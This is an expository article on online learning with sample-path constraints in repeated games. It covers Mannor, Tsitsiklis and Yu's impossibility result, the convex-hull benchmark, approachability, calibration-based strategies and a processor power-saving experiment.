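# Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu on online learning with sample-path constraints

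## Repeated play with a limit on the average penalty

In online learning with sample-path constraints, a problem in the theory of repeated games, a learner chooses an action in each of many rounds and assumes nothing about its opponent. Each round brings a reward and a penalty, and the long-run average penalty must stay within a given limit. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, compared the average reward such a learner can guarantee with the best it could have earned within the limit had it known the opponent's choices in advance. They proved that the learner cannot in general match that ideal. They also found a lower benchmark that the learner can always match, and showed that with only one constraint, no continuous benchmark it can always match is higher.

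Most of these results date from three years earlier, when *Online Learning with Constraints* (2006) by Mannor and Tsitsiklis announced the impossibility result, the lower benchmark, its optimality under a single constraint and an explicit strategy for reaching it. They presented that paper in Pittsburgh that June at COLT, the annual conference on learning theory. The version with Yu appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in March 2009 and added faster heuristic algorithms and an experiment on saving power in a computer's processor. *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* (2022) credits the 2009 paper with first proposing the general set-up in which single decisions may break a constraint so long as the whole sequence respects it.

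### The game

The motivating example is a wireless transmitter. More power makes a message more likely to get through, but the power needed depends on the channel and on other users' activity, neither of which is known beforehand. The transmitter's owner wants a high rate of successful transmissions while keeping average power consumption below some threshold. Bernstein and Shimkin (2013), in *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms*, describe another case in which a program combines the outputs of several yes-or-no classifiers and must find as many true positives as possible while keeping the false positive rate below a limit.

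The learner has a finite set of actions A, and the opponent has a finite set B. The literature calls the opponent Nature because its aims are unspecified. In each round, the learner chooses a and Nature chooses b simultaneously. The learner then receives a random reward with mean R(a,b) and a random penalty with mean C(a,b), where R and C are fixed matrices. A penalty may have several components, such as power and delay, so each entry of C is in general a vector. The designer also fixes a closed convex set T of acceptable average penalties. Often T only requires the average penalty to be at most c0.

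A strategy for the learner maps the history of play to a mixed action, a probability distribution over A from which the learner draws its next move. Nature has a strategy of the same kind, so it can react to all of the learner's past moves but not to the learner's current draw.

Let r̂(t) and ĉ(t) be the average reward and average penalty over the first t rounds. The learner wants r̂(t) to be high, and it must make the distance between ĉ(t) and T shrink to zero with probability one, whatever Nature does. This second requirement, the sample-path constraint, is stricter than a limit on the expected penalty. Suppose full power incurs a penalty of 1 per round, silence incurs none, and the limit is 1/2. A transmitter that tosses a coin once, then either always uses full power or always stays silent, has an expected average penalty of 1/2, but its actual average is 1 with probability 1/2, which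 violates the sample-path constraint. The constraint does allow penalties above the limit in individual rounds, and even long early stretches with an average above it, if later play makes up for them.

The player tries to maximise the reward but only has to keep the penalty within bounds. Mannor and colleagues note that maximising the reward minus the penalty would therefore be a different and much simpler problem.

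### Regret without constraints

Leave the penalties aside for a moment. Against an arbitrary opponent the learner cannot promise itself any fixed amount of reward, since, as Perchet (2013), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration*, observes, Nature might hand out zero in every round no matter what the learner does. The usual way round this is to let the target depend on what Nature did. Let q̂(t) be the empirical distribution, the fractions of the first t rounds in which Nature used each of its actions. The best single action in hindsight would have earned

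max over a of Σ_b q̂(t)(b) R(a,b),

and the learner's regret is this number minus r̂(t). The order of Nature's moves drops out of the benchmark and only their frequencies count.

James Hannan, a statistician at Michigan State University, proved in 1957 that a learner with no prior knowledge can drive its regret to zero against every opponent. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010), in *A Conversation with James Hannan*, describe his strategy, in which the learner plays a smoothed version of the best reply to the frequencies seen so far in each round. They suspect that his cryptic style and notation helped keep the result unnoticed for so long. Computer scientists rediscovered it in the 1990s, and strategies with vanishing regret are now called "Hannan consistent".

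The smoothing matters because every rule with this property must randomise at least some of the time, as Fudenberg and Levine emphasise in *Conditional Universal Consistency*. The game of matching pennies shows why. Each player picks one of two actions, and the learner earns 1 if the picks match and 0 if they differ. If the learner's rule is deterministic, Nature can work out the next move and mismatch it every time, so the learner earns nothing. Always playing the action Nature used more often would have matched at least half the time, so the regret never falls below 1/2.

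### The constrained benchmark

Once there is a penalty limit, the hindsight comparison has to respect it too. Suppose the learner knew that Nature's frequencies would come out as q, and had to commit to one mixed action p for the whole game. It would solve

maximise Σ_{a,b} p(a) q(b) R(a,b) over mixed actions p,
subject to Σ_{a,b} p(a) q(b) C(a,b) ∈ T.

The optimal value, as a function of q, is the reward-in-hindsight r*(q). Computing it for a given q means solving a convex program, which is linear if finitely many linear inequalities describe T. Without a constraint, some single action is always among the best replies to q, but with a limit on the average penalty, the best reply may have to mix a high-reward action with a low-penalty one.

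Take matching pennies again, with q now the frequency of Nature's first action. Under a ceiling of c0 = 1, with no penalty ever above 1, the constraint does nothing and r*(q) = max(q, 1−q). Now let each match cost a penalty of 1 as well as earning a reward of 1, and lower the ceiling to c0 = 1/2. Average penalty and average reward are then the same number, so no admissible p earns more than 1/2. A fair coin earns exactly 1/2 against any q. Hence r*(q) = 1/2 everywhere, and a learner facing a Nature that plays its first action 90 per cent of the time gets no benefit from the lopsidedness. (The matrix printed in the 2009 paper charges the penalty for mismatches instead. With that matrix the ceiling of 1/2 would never bind, because the best reply to any q is also the cheapest; the value of 1/2 that the paper states needs penalty and reward to coincide.)

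Mannor and colleagues give a second small game, in which the learner's action alone settles the penalty. The learner's first action always costs 1 and earns 1 when Nature plays its own first action. The second is free and earns 1 when Nature plays its second. Let q be the frequency of Nature's second action this time. A learner who puts weight p on the costly action earns p(1−q) + (1−p)q and pays p, which gives:

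| Ceiling c0 | Weight allowed on the costly action | r*(q) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | anything | max(q, 1−q) |
| 1/2 | at most 1/2 | max(q, 1/2) |
| 0 | none | q |

Tightening the ceiling can only lower r*, since it removes options from the program.

An important difference between the two games is that the learner can work out its admissible mixed actions before play begins in the second, but not in matching pennies with c0 = 1/2. There, p meets the limit against q exactly when (2p−1)(2q−1) ≤ 0, where p and q are the weights that the learner and Nature put on their first actions. So if Nature favours its first action, the learner must not favour its own first action, and likewise for their second actions. Except for p = 1/2, whether a given p is allowed depends on frequencies that the learner will only know at the end.

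The problem resembles online convex optimisation but is not an instance of it, because Nature's moves help to determine what is feasible. In online convex optimisation, the learner picks a point from a convex set F in each round, then sees a convex cost function, and tries to keep its total cost close to that of the best fixed point of F. The costs are unpredictable, but F is known and fixed, so the learner can always stay inside it. Mannor and colleagues found no way to reduce one formulation to the other and, given their negative result, thought it unlikely that a reduction exists.

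### What it means to attain a benchmark

Let r be any function that assigns a number to each distribution q over Nature's actions. It is attainable if the learner has a strategy such that, against every strategy of Nature and with probability one,

1. the lower limit of r̂(t) − r(q̂(t)), as t grows, is at least zero, and
2. the distance from ĉ(t) to T tends to zero.

The same strategy has to work against every Nature. The benchmark r(q̂(t)) can also keep changing during play, because q̂(t) need not converge. Nature can play one action for a long stretch and then another for a longer stretch, and the first condition requires the average reward to stay at or above r(q̂(t)) throughout, apart from a shortfall that tends to zero. A strategy that falls short by a fixed amount infinitely often fails this condition, even if it does well at most times.

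To ensure that the learner can meet the limit, the theory assumes that for every mixed action q of Nature, the learner has a mixed action p whose expected penalty against q lies in T. If some q had no such p, Nature could play that q in every round, and the average penalty would end up outside T whatever the learner did. The assumption lets p depend on q, so it does not require a single p that is safe against every q.

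### Blackwell's approachability theorem

Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, proved the theorem for games with vector payoffs that is needed to get from a reply for each q to one strategy that works against an unknown Nature. When the payoff is a single number, von Neumann's minimax theorem makes that step in one round. If the player can earn at least v in reply to each mixed action of the opponent, then a single mixed action earns at least v against all of them. The same implication is false for vector payoffs. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives a simple counterexample. Each player picks a number between 0 and 1, the payoff is the pair (x, y), and the player who picks x wants x = y. That player can match a known y, but no x chosen in advance works for every y.

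Repetition rescues the player. If it copies its opponent's previous number each time, the average of its own numbers after n rounds differs from the average of the opponent's by at most 1/n, so the average payoff closes in on the diagonal. Blackwell's name for this is approachability. A set S is approachable if the learner has a strategy that brings the average payoff vector to S with probability one, at a rate that does not depend on what Nature does. For a closed convex S the theorem gives an exact test:

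S is approachable if and only if, for every mixed action q of Nature, the learner has a mixed action p whose expected payoff against q lies in S.

If the test fails at some q, Nature can repeat that q, and by the law of large numbers the average payoff stays a fixed distance away from S. If the test holds at every q, the learner can make the average payoff approach S with the following strategy. Suppose the average payoff so far is a point x outside S, and let y be the point of S nearest to x. S lies on the far side of the hyperplane through y perpendicular to the line from x to y. Measured only along that line, payoffs are single numbers again, so the minimax theorem applies. Since the learner has a reply to each q that puts the expected payoff in S, it has one mixed action that keeps the expected payoff on or beyond the hyperplane whatever Nature does next. The learner plays that action,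 recomputes the average and repeats.

In Perchet's version of the proof, if D(n) is the expected squared distance from S after n rounds, then

D(n+1) ≤ (n/(n+1))² D(n) + κ/(n+1)²,

with κ a constant that depends on the size of the payoffs. By induction D(n) ≤ κ/n, and the distance itself shrinks roughly like 1/√n. The learner never needs to know q. The replies serve only to show that a suitable action exists at each step. Checking that they do exist can be hard, though: Perchet notes that the test is NP-hard in general, even when S is a single point.

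### The value of the constrained game

The theorem settles at once which constant benchmarks are attainable. Treat reward and penalty together as one vector payoff, and for a number α consider the set of pairs with reward at least α and penalty in T. This set is closed and convex. The learner has a reply to q that lands in it exactly when r*(q) ≥ α. So the set is approachable if and only if α is no larger than

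v = inf over q of r*(q),

which Mannor and colleagues call the value of the constrained game. They credit Shimkin with an earlier proof, in a broader class of games, that a learner can secure it. For any target above v, Nature has a strategy that forces the learner either to fall short of the target by a fixed margin or to violate the penalty limit.

In matching pennies, v is 1/2 with or without the limit. In the second game, v is 1/2 if c0 is at least 1/2. If c0 is lower, v equals c0, because Nature can keep playing its first action, against which only the costly action earns anything. The infimum over q must stay on the outside in the definition of v. In ordinary zero-sum games the two players' optimisations can be swapped, but here the set of p that the learner may use depends on q, and the admissible pairs (p, q) need not form a convex region. In matching pennies with c0 = 1/2, they fill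 two opposite quarters of the unit square.

A guarantee of v is rather pessimistic, because it is set by the worst q even if Nature never plays anything like it. A constrained version of Hannan's theorem would improve the guarantee to r*(q̂(t)). Blackwell showed how to derive the unconstrained theorem from approachability before Hannan's paper came out, and Bernstein and Shimkin set out the argument. Let the payoff vector record the reward together with Nature's action, so that its average is the pair (r̂(t), q̂(t)), and let S be the set of pairs (u, q) in which u is at least the best unconstrained reward against q. For every q, the best reply gives a pair in S. S is also convex, because the best unconstrained reward is the maximum of a fixed collection of linear functions of q, one for each action. So S is approachable, and approaching it means having no regret.

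The natural way to handle penalties is to add them to the vector, require that they lie in T, and replace the unconstrained benchmark with r*. Each q still has a reply, which is a solution of the program for r*(q). But r* need not be convex, because the set over which it takes its maximum now changes with q, and in general r* is not attainable.

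## Why the best constrained reward in hindsight cannot be guaranteed

To prove that r* is not always attainable, Mannor and colleagues use a game with two actions for each player, one penalty, and a ceiling of c0 = 0. The learner picks a row and Nature picks a column.

| | Column one | Column two |
|---|---|---|
| Row one | reward 1, penalty −1 | reward 1, penalty 1 |
| Row two | reward 0, penalty −1 | reward −1, penalty −1 |

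A negative penalty works as a credit that the learner can set against later penalties. Row one always earns a higher reward than row two. Row one adds credit against column one but uses credit against column two.

Let q be the frequency of column two and p the weight that the learner puts on row one. The average reward is p − (1−p)q, and the average penalty is 2pq − 1. Both rise with p, so the learner wants the largest p with 2pq ≤ 1. If q is at most 1/2, it can play row one all the time and earn 1. If q is larger, the best it can do is p = 1/(2q), and substituting this into the reward gives

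r*(q) = 1 for q ≤ 1/2,
r*(q) = 1/2 + 1/(2q) − q for q ≥ 1/2.

This function is flat up to q = 1/2 and then bends downwards, so it is not convex. The straight line between its endpoints, 1 − q, lies below it everywhere in between. That line is the convex hull of r*, meaning the largest convex function that lies nowhere above r*. (A convex function that is at most 1 at q = 0 and at most 0 at q = 1 cannot rise above the line joining those two points.)

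| q | Best weight on row one | r*(q) | Convex hull, 1 − q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 2/3 | 5/12 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

### The order of Nature's moves

The gap is widest at q = 1/2. To see how it arises, suppose Nature plays column two for n rounds and then column one for n rounds. A learner that knew this in advance could play row one throughout, accumulating a penalty of n in the first half and offsetting it in the second. It would earn 1 per round, which is r*(1/2).

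A learner that does not know the schedule cannot risk this, because column one may never come. If Nature kept playing column two, the average penalty would stay at 1. To be safe, the learner can play row one in only half the rounds, gaining 1 in those and losing 1 in the rest, for an average reward of 0. When column one arrives, the learner earns 1 per round, so its average reward over the whole game is 1/2. Its average penalty ends at −1/2, but this slack comes too late to use.

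If column one comes first, the learner can play row one throughout. Its total penalty falls to −n in the first half and returns to zero in the second, so it earns 1 per round without its average penalty ever rising above zero. The column frequencies are the same in both orders, so the target r* is also the same.

One pair of phases does not yet prove anything, because the sample-path constraint lets the learner overspend for any finite stretch. The proof therefore gives Nature a strategy that it can repeat for ever:

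1. Play column two for at least one round, and go on playing it as long as the learner has used row one in more than 3/4 of all rounds so far.
2. Play column one for the same number of rounds, then go back to step 1.

Suppose one of Nature's visits to step 1 never ends. Then q̂(t) tends to 1 while the learner's share of row one stays above 3/4, so the long-run average penalty is at least 2 × 3/4 − 1 = 1/2, which breaks the constraint. A learner that meets the constraint must therefore let Nature reach step 2 again and again.

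Now let t′ be the round in which step 1 ends on one of these occasions, and t the round in which the following step 2 ends. At t′ the learner has used row one in at most 3/4 of the rounds. Step 2 lasts no longer than everything that came before it, so t′ ≥ t/2. Even if the learner plays row one throughout step 2, its total number of row-one rounds by time t is at most

(3/4)t′ + (t − t′) = t − t′/4 ≤ (7/8)t.

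Row two never earns more than 0, so the average reward at time t is at most 7/8, apart from random fluctuations that die out. Nature has used both columns equally often by then, so r*(q̂(t)) = 1. The learner therefore falls short of r* by at least 1/8 infinitely often, so r* is not attainable.

The same calculation works for any threshold θ strictly between 1/2 and 1, not just 3/4, and bounds the average reward by (1+θ)/2. This bound can overstate the learner's reward, because it counts every row-two round as earning 0, while those against column two earn −1.

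Later papers tend to state the result in terms of totals. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) describes it as a fundamental impossibility: no learner can always keep both its total regret and its total constraint violation growing more slowly than the number of rounds, if regret is measured against the best fixed action that meets the limit over the whole horizon. Such an action can still break the limit in some rounds. At q = 1/2 it is row one, which breaks the limit each time Nature plays column two and meets it only on average. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) restates the impossibility for a fixed comparator that has to be feasible only in the long run.

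### The convex hull as a ceiling

The two-phase trick works in other games too. Suppose q is a weighted average of other distributions, q = λ_1 q_1 + … + λ_k q_k. Nature can then produce q by playing each q_i for a share λ_i of the time. A learner that could carry no credit from one phase to another would earn at most r*(q_i) in each. The lowest total that Nature can arrange in this way is

inf { Σ λ_i r*(q_i) : λ_i ≥ 0, Σ λ_i = 1, Σ λ_i q_i = q },

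and this is the convex hull of r* at q. In the example, Nature splits q into pure column two, worth 0 to the learner, and pure column one, worth 1, which gives q × 0 + (1−q) × 1 = 1 − q.

Mannor and colleagues work with the closed convex hull, r^c. It equals the convex hull wherever q gives every action of Nature some weight, and it is continuous everywhere, including at the boundary, where some action has no weight. The learner can always attain r^c with the strategies described in the next section. Theorem 8 of the paper shows that no continuous attainable function exceeds r^c at any q when there is a single penalty whose average must be at most c0.

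The proof supposes that some continuous attainable function r̃ exceeds r^c somewhere. By continuity, it exceeds r^c by more than some ε > 0 at an interior point q. Nature picks a split of q for which Σ λ_i r*(q_i) is less than r̃(q) − ε/2, and plays the parts q_i in successive phases over a long run of τ rounds. Nature must still choose the order of the phases, and a bad order would let the learner build up credit in one phase and use it in a later one, as happened when column one came first.

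Let f_i(c) be the highest average reward the learner can earn against q_i while keeping the average penalty in that phase at or below c. This is the value of a linear program, so f_i is concave and never decreases as c rises, and f_i(c0) = r*(q_i). Its slope just to the right of c0 is the rate at which this reward rises as the limit is loosened. Nature plays the phases with the steepest slopes first. In the example, reward and penalty against column two are both 2p − 1, so f(c) = c near c0 = 0 and the slope is 1. Against column one the penalty is −1 whatever the learner does, so loosening the limit adds no reward and the slope is 0. Nature therefore plays column two first.

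Now let the learner know the whole schedule in advance. Its problem is to choose an average penalty c_i for each phase so as to maximise Σ λ_i f_i(c_i), and at every switch between phases the running average must be within the limit:

λ_1 c_1 + … + λ_m c_m ≤ c0 (λ_1 + … + λ_m), for m = 1, …, k.

Nature repeats the schedule with ever larger τ, so that each run is much longer than all the play before it. If the learner were over the limit by a fixed amount at some switch in every run, the excess would recur for ever and violate the sample-path constraint.

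The learner can't do better than setting every c_i to c0. Suppose some c_i exceed c0, and let j be the earliest such phase. To be within the limit at the end of phase j, the learner must have kept c_s below c0 in some earlier phase s. Now move a little penalty from phase j to phase s. Because f_s and f_j are concave, each unit moved adds at least the slope of f_s at c0 to the reward and removes at most the slope of f_j at c0. Phase s came earlier, so its slope is at least as steep, and the exchange doesn't reduce the total reward. The running average also stays within the limit at every switch, since no phase before j goes above c0. Repeating such exchanges, and then raising any c_i still below c0, brings every phase to c0.

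So even a learner who knows the full schedule earns at most Σ λ_i r*(q_i) per round, apart from random fluctuations. At the end of each run, Nature's frequencies are close to q and the learner is about ε/2 short of r̃. This happens infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption that r̃ is attainable.

### Two or more constraints

The argument needs a single ranking of the phases. With two penalties, such as power and delay, each phase has two slopes, and a looser delay limit may be worth nothing in the phase where a looser power limit is worth most. Mannor and colleagues noted that their proof did not seem to extend to multiple penalties and left open whether the theorem did. *Approachability in Unknown Games* (Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz, 2014) proves an analogous impossibility for vector payoffs and allows any number of penalties, but its theorem for the constrained problem concerns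 targets that a learner can reach. The most recent proof of the ceiling, in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026), still assumes a single constraint.

A small game that appears in none of these papers shows that the theorem fails with two penalties. Nature's actions are X and Y, and the ceiling on each penalty is 0.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
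| Bold | reward 1, power 1, delay −1 | reward 1, power −1, delay 1 |
| Cautious | reward −1, power −1, delay −1 | reward −1, power −1, delay −1 |

Let q be the frequency of Y. A learner that is bold with weight p earns 2p − 1, and must satisfy 2p(1−q) ≤ 1 to meet the power limit and 2pq ≤ 1 to meet the delay limit. The best constrained reward in hindsight, r*, is therefore 0 at q = 0 and q = 1, and rises to 1 at q = 1/2. Since r* is never negative and is 0 at both ends, its convex hull is 0 for every q.

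Neither order of phases works well for nature. If it plays X for n rounds and then Y for n rounds, the power limit lets the learner be bold only half the time against X, for an average reward of 0. During those rounds, however, the learner builds up credit on delay, which lets it be bold in every round of Y. It earns 1/2 on average, and by symmetry it earns the same if Y comes first.

The learner can guarantee min(q, 1−q) against every Nature. It plays bold when both average penalties are below 0, and otherwise tosses a fair coin to choose between bold and cautious. When it tosses the coin, each penalty is at least as likely to be −1 as 1, whatever Nature plays, so neither average can stay above 0 by any fixed amount.

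To bound the reward, suppose the average power penalty is at or above 0 after t rounds. The learner has then been bold against X in at least t/2 of them. Its total reward is twice the number of bold rounds minus t, so it is at least twice the number of bold rounds against Y. Since the learner is bold with probability at least 1/2 in every round, this is at least the number of times Nature has played Y, up to fluctuations that vanish in the average. The average reward is therefore at least q. If delay has reached the limit instead, the same reasoning gives 1 − q. Between these times, the learner earns 1 in every round, while the count of Nature's rarer action grows by at most 1 per round, so the guarantee still holds.

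The function min(q, 1−q) is continuous and lies above the hull at every q strictly between 0 and 1. With several constraints, the learner can therefore attain the hull, but the hull is not, in general, the highest attainable benchmark. None of these papers identifies the highest one.

### Benchmarks that are not continuous

Even with one penalty, requiring benchmarks to be continuous rules out some that a learner can attain. Mannor and colleagues note that the choice of c0 is critical to their counterexample, and that r* may be attainable if c0 is −1. With that ceiling, row one is admissible only if Nature never plays column two, so r*(0) = 1, but r*(q) = −q for every q above 0. The learner attains this by playing row one until column two first appears and row two from then on, since the effect of one excessive penalty on the average vanishes over time. The closed hull is −q everywhere, so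 it is 0 at q = 0, where the learner earns 1.

Gibbs and colleagues removed the restriction, proving that with a single constraint every attainable benchmark, continuous or not, lies on or below the convex hull of r* without the closure. This hull can be higher than the closed hull only at the boundary, as in the example just given. They also require the learner to meet the limit and the benchmark only in expectation, so their upper bound applies to more strategies.

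Gibbs and colleagues keep the 2009 proof's schedule of phases, with the steepest slopes first, but change how each run ends. In the original proof, Nature draws its actions at random, so its frequencies end up near q but not exactly at it, and continuity is needed to show that the benchmark there is close to its value at q. The new proof ends each run with a correction phase, in which Nature plays whichever actions bring its frequencies to exactly q. This phase takes up a vanishing share of the run, so it hardly affects the average reward. The method works for every q with rational coordinates, which is enough because Nature's frequencies are always rational. Gibbs and colleagues needed the sharper ceiling to study when an expert should review an AI system's decisions, a problem in which the closed hull is no higher than the reward from reviewing decisions at random.

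### When the learner can match r*

The obstacle disappears if only one of the players affects the penalty. If that player is the learner, the set of admissible mixed actions is the same for every q. Then r*, like the unconstrained benchmark, is a maximum of fixed linear functions of q and is therefore convex. It equals its own convex hull, so the learner can attain it. The second small game of the previous section is an example. *Constrained no-regret learning* (Du and Lehrer, 2020) studies another, which limits how often the learner uses each of its own actions and compares the learner with the fixed mixed actions that satisfy all of these limits.

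If Nature alone affects the penalty, the learner cannot influence whether the average penalty stays within T. The standing assumption is that the learner can meet this limit against every q, so the limit must always hold. r* is therefore the ordinary unconstrained benchmark.

Each condition is sufficient, but neither is necessary. In matching pennies with a ceiling of 1/2, both players affect the penalty, yet choosing actions by flipping a fair coin attains r*.

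The learner can also match r* if Nature draws each action independently from one fixed distribution q, even when there are several constraints. Nature then cannot arrange its actions in a harmful order, and the observed frequencies of its actions estimate q increasingly accurately. The learner can solve the program for r* with this estimate in place of q. It should loosen the constraints slightly, by an amount that shrinks to zero more slowly than the estimation error, so that the best mixed action against the true q eventually satisfies the loosened constraints. Its average penalty still converges to the allowed set, and its average reward converges to r*(q).

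*A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* gives rates for a more general problem, in which the learner does not need to know the rewards and penalties of its actions beforehand. If some strategy satisfies all the constraints by a fixed margin, both the total regret and the total violation over N rounds grow no faster than √N, up to logarithmic factors. Without such a margin, the paper's bound for both is N^(3/4), so their averages per round still go to zero.

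## Strategies that reach the convex hull

The learner can always match the closed convex hull r^c, even though it cannot always match r*. Mannor and colleagues proved this in their Theorem 5, using the approachability argument that fails for r* and changing only the target to r^c.

### The existence proof

Let the payoff vector of each round record the reward, the penalty and Nature's action, with action b written as e(b), a list of zeros with a 1 in position b. After t rounds the average vector is (r̂(t), ĉ(t), q̂(t)). The learner tries to bring this average to the set

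S = {(u, c, q) : u ≥ r^c(q) and c ∈ T}.

S is convex because r^c is a convex function and T is a convex set. By Blackwell's theorem, S is therefore approachable if, for every q, the learner has a reply whose expected payoff lies in S. One such reply is p*(q), the mixed action that solves the program for r*(q), because its expected penalty lies in T and its expected reward, r*(q), is never below r^c(q). The program always has a solution, since by assumption the learner can meet the limit against every q.

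Approaching S is enough to attain the benchmark. If the average vector is within δ of S, then ĉ(t) is within δ of T, and r̂(t) is at least r^c(q) − δ for some q within δ of q̂(t). Because r^c is continuous, r^c(q) is close to r^c(q̂(t)), so the learner's shortfall tends to zero as δ does. The hull without its closure can be discontinuous at the boundary, where this last step would fail.

The proof shows that a strategy exists, but it gives no practical way to compute one. Blackwell's strategy needs the point of S nearest to the current average in every round. Evaluating r^c at even a single q means searching over all the ways to split q into other distributions, and Mannor and colleagues did not know whether S has an efficient description. (The general NP-hardness of testing approachability, which Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved in 2009, is no obstacle here, since the replies p*(q) settle the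 question for S.)

The 2009 paper quotes a general convergence rate of t^(−1/3) and suggests that t^(−1/2) might be possible. The slower rate probably comes from the definition of approachability, which uses the same ε for the allowed distance and the allowed probability of failure. Under Blackwell's strategy, the probability that the average is ever more than ε from the set after round t is at most a constant divided by ε²t. Setting this bound equal to ε gives an ε of order t^(−1/3). If the probability of failure is held fixed instead, the distance shrinks like t^(−1/2).

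### Replying to a calibrated forecast

Mannor and colleagues also gave an explicit strategy that never uses S. Before each round a forecaster draws a forecast q_t, a distribution over Nature's actions. The forecasts are calibrated if, for every measurable set Q of distributions and all strategies of the two players,

(1/t) Σ_{τ≤t} 1{q_τ ∈ Q} (e(b_τ) − q_τ) → 0 with probability one,

where b_τ is Nature's action in round τ and 1{q_τ ∈ Q} equals 1 when the forecast falls in Q and 0 otherwise. For a weather forecaster this means that it rains on about 40 per cent of the days with a 40 per cent forecast, unless such days make up a vanishing share of the total. A calibrated forecaster has to randomise. If Nature could predict the forecast, it could send rain whenever the forecast was below 1/2 and keep the day dry otherwise.

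The learner plays p*(q_t), the best constrained reply to the forecast q_t. By Theorem 10, this strategy attains r^c. To prove this, we sort the rounds into finitely many groups, so that within group i all forecasts are close to one distribution q_i and all replies are close to p_i = p*(q_i). Let w_i be the share of rounds in group i. Because the forecasts are calibrated, the frequencies of Nature's actions in group i are close to q_i. The learner draws its action from roughly p_i without seeing Nature's move, so the pair (a, b) occurs in about p_i(a) q_i(b) of the group's rounds.

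The average penalty over the whole game is therefore close to a weighted average of the expected penalties of p_i against q_i. Each of those lies in T, and so does their average, because T is convex. The average reward is close to Σ w_i r*(q_i), and by the definition of the hull

Σ w_i r*(q_i) ≥ r^c(Σ w_i q_i).

Applying calibration to the set of all distributions shows that Σ w_i q_i is close to q̂(t), so r^c(Σ w_i q_i) is close to r^c(q̂(t)) by continuity. The groups can be made arbitrarily fine, so all the approximation errors vanish in the limit.

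How far the learner's average reward exceeds the hull depends on the forecasts, and more accurate forecasts can lower that reward. In the two-column game of the previous section, with its ceiling of 0, this happens when Nature alternates between the columns. A forecast of 1/2 in every round matches Nature's frequencies, and the learner then plays row one throughout and earns 1 per round. Forecasts that name the correct column every round also match the frequencies. With these forecasts, the learner plays row one against column one, earning 1, and chooses its row by a fair coin toss against column two, earning 0 on average. Its average reward drops to 1/2, exactly the hull, because it meets the limit against each forecast separately and never uses the credit it builds up against column one.

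### The cost of calibration

The calibrated forecasters known in 2009 restricted their predictions to a grid of distributions and gradually refined it. The number of grid points grows exponentially with m, the number of Nature's actions, and Mannor and colleagues knew of no computationally efficient method. According to Peng's *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025), the older methods need (1/ε)^Θ(m) rounds to reach an average error of ε. Peng also recounts Hazan and Kakade's 2012 result that, under a standard complexity assumption, no deterministic polynomial-time forecaster can make the error as small as 1/m³, even under a weaker definition of calibration. Hazan and Kakade left open how many rounds a randomised forecaster needs.

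Peng's forecaster was the first to need only a polynomial number of rounds in m at any fixed accuracy. It needs about m^(1/ε²) rounds, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Each day it picks at random one of roughly log(m)/ε² simple forecasters, each of which reports outcome frequencies over a recent window of a different length. Peng also proved that at least m^Ω(log(1/ε)) rounds are necessary, so the degree of the polynomial must grow as ε shrinks.

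In October 2026, Fishelson and Mohri's *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* reduced the number of rounds required to m^O(1/ε). After each round, their forecaster stores a weighted average of all outcomes so far, with weights 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on going back in time. It then draws its next forecast at random from the stored averages, using the same weights to favour recent ones. Over T rounds, this takes on the order of m log²T arithmetic operations per round. They also proved a quantitative result related to Theorem 10. If the learner plays the mixture of its replies to the possible forecasts, its distance from the target set is at most the average calibration error, in a suitable norm.

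Each forecast now takes little computation, but the guarantee still improves very slowly as the number of rounds T grows. Fishelson and Mohri's error bound is proportional to log m / log T, so halving it requires squaring T. Better rates exist when m is small, but Peng cites a lower bound of T^0.543 on the total calibration error even for two actions. The average calibration error therefore falls no faster than about T^(−0.457), and a bound derived from that error cannot reach T^(−1/2).

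### Two heuristics and a power-saving experiment

Without an efficient calibrated forecaster, Mannor and colleagues turned to two heuristics. Their weighted predictor keeps a weight for every action and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. When Nature plays b, the predictor multiplies the weight of each action a by

exp(η (R(a,b) − λC(a,b))),

where η is a step size and λ is a price on the penalty. If the average penalty is above c0, λ doubles; otherwise it halves. In the experiment λ stayed between 0.001 and 1,000.

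The other heuristic, the tracking forecaster, maintains a single forecast f of Nature's next action and moves it part of the way towards each action it observes:

f_t = f_{t−1} + t^(−s) (e(b_t) − f_{t−1}), with s between 0 and 1.

Recent actions count for more than old ones. The learner plays the best constrained reply to f while the average penalty is within the limit. Otherwise, it plays the action with the lowest forecast penalty.

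The paper does not prove that either heuristic attains r^c or meets the limit against every Nature. The tracking forecaster can break the limit in a game of matching pennies where matches are penalized and the ceiling on the average penalty is 1/2. Once the average penalty exceeds 1/2, the learner plays whichever action is less likely to match according to f. Nature can also compute f, so it can play the same action and force a match in every round. The average penalty then climbs to 1, although a learner tossing a fair coin would have kept it at 1/2. Mannor and colleagues describe this forecaster as calibrated when Nature has only two actions, but that can hold only under a weaker definition than the one above, since past play fully determines the forecast.

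They tested both heuristics on the problem of saving power in a computer's processor. Windows interrupts the processor every 16 milliseconds, and each time the learner decides when to switch it to a low-power state before the next interrupt. The experiment divided this interval into ten parts. The learner's action a, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, means switching the processor off after a fraction a of the interval. Nature's action b is the moment at which other hardware sends an interrupt, or 0 if there is none. The reward is the fraction of the interval that the processor spends switched off before an interrupt wakes it. If other hardware interrupts the processor while it is off, the user may notice a delay, and the learner incurs a penalty of 1.

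The data came from MobileMark 2005, a benchmark that simulates an average Windows user. The 90-minute recording contains more than 500,000 interrupts, including periodic ones. Mannor and colleagues ran both heuristics with a range of ceilings and looked more closely at c0 = 0.3, which allows a delay in 30 per cent of intervals. At the same average penalty, the tracking forecaster earned more reward than the weighted predictor.

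This is fairly weak evidence. It comes from one recording, and the paper reports the results only as plots, without a measure of uncertainty or a comparison of either heuristic with r* or r^c. A recording also cannot react to the learner, so the test gives little evidence of how the heuristics would perform against an opponent that can, which the theory allows.

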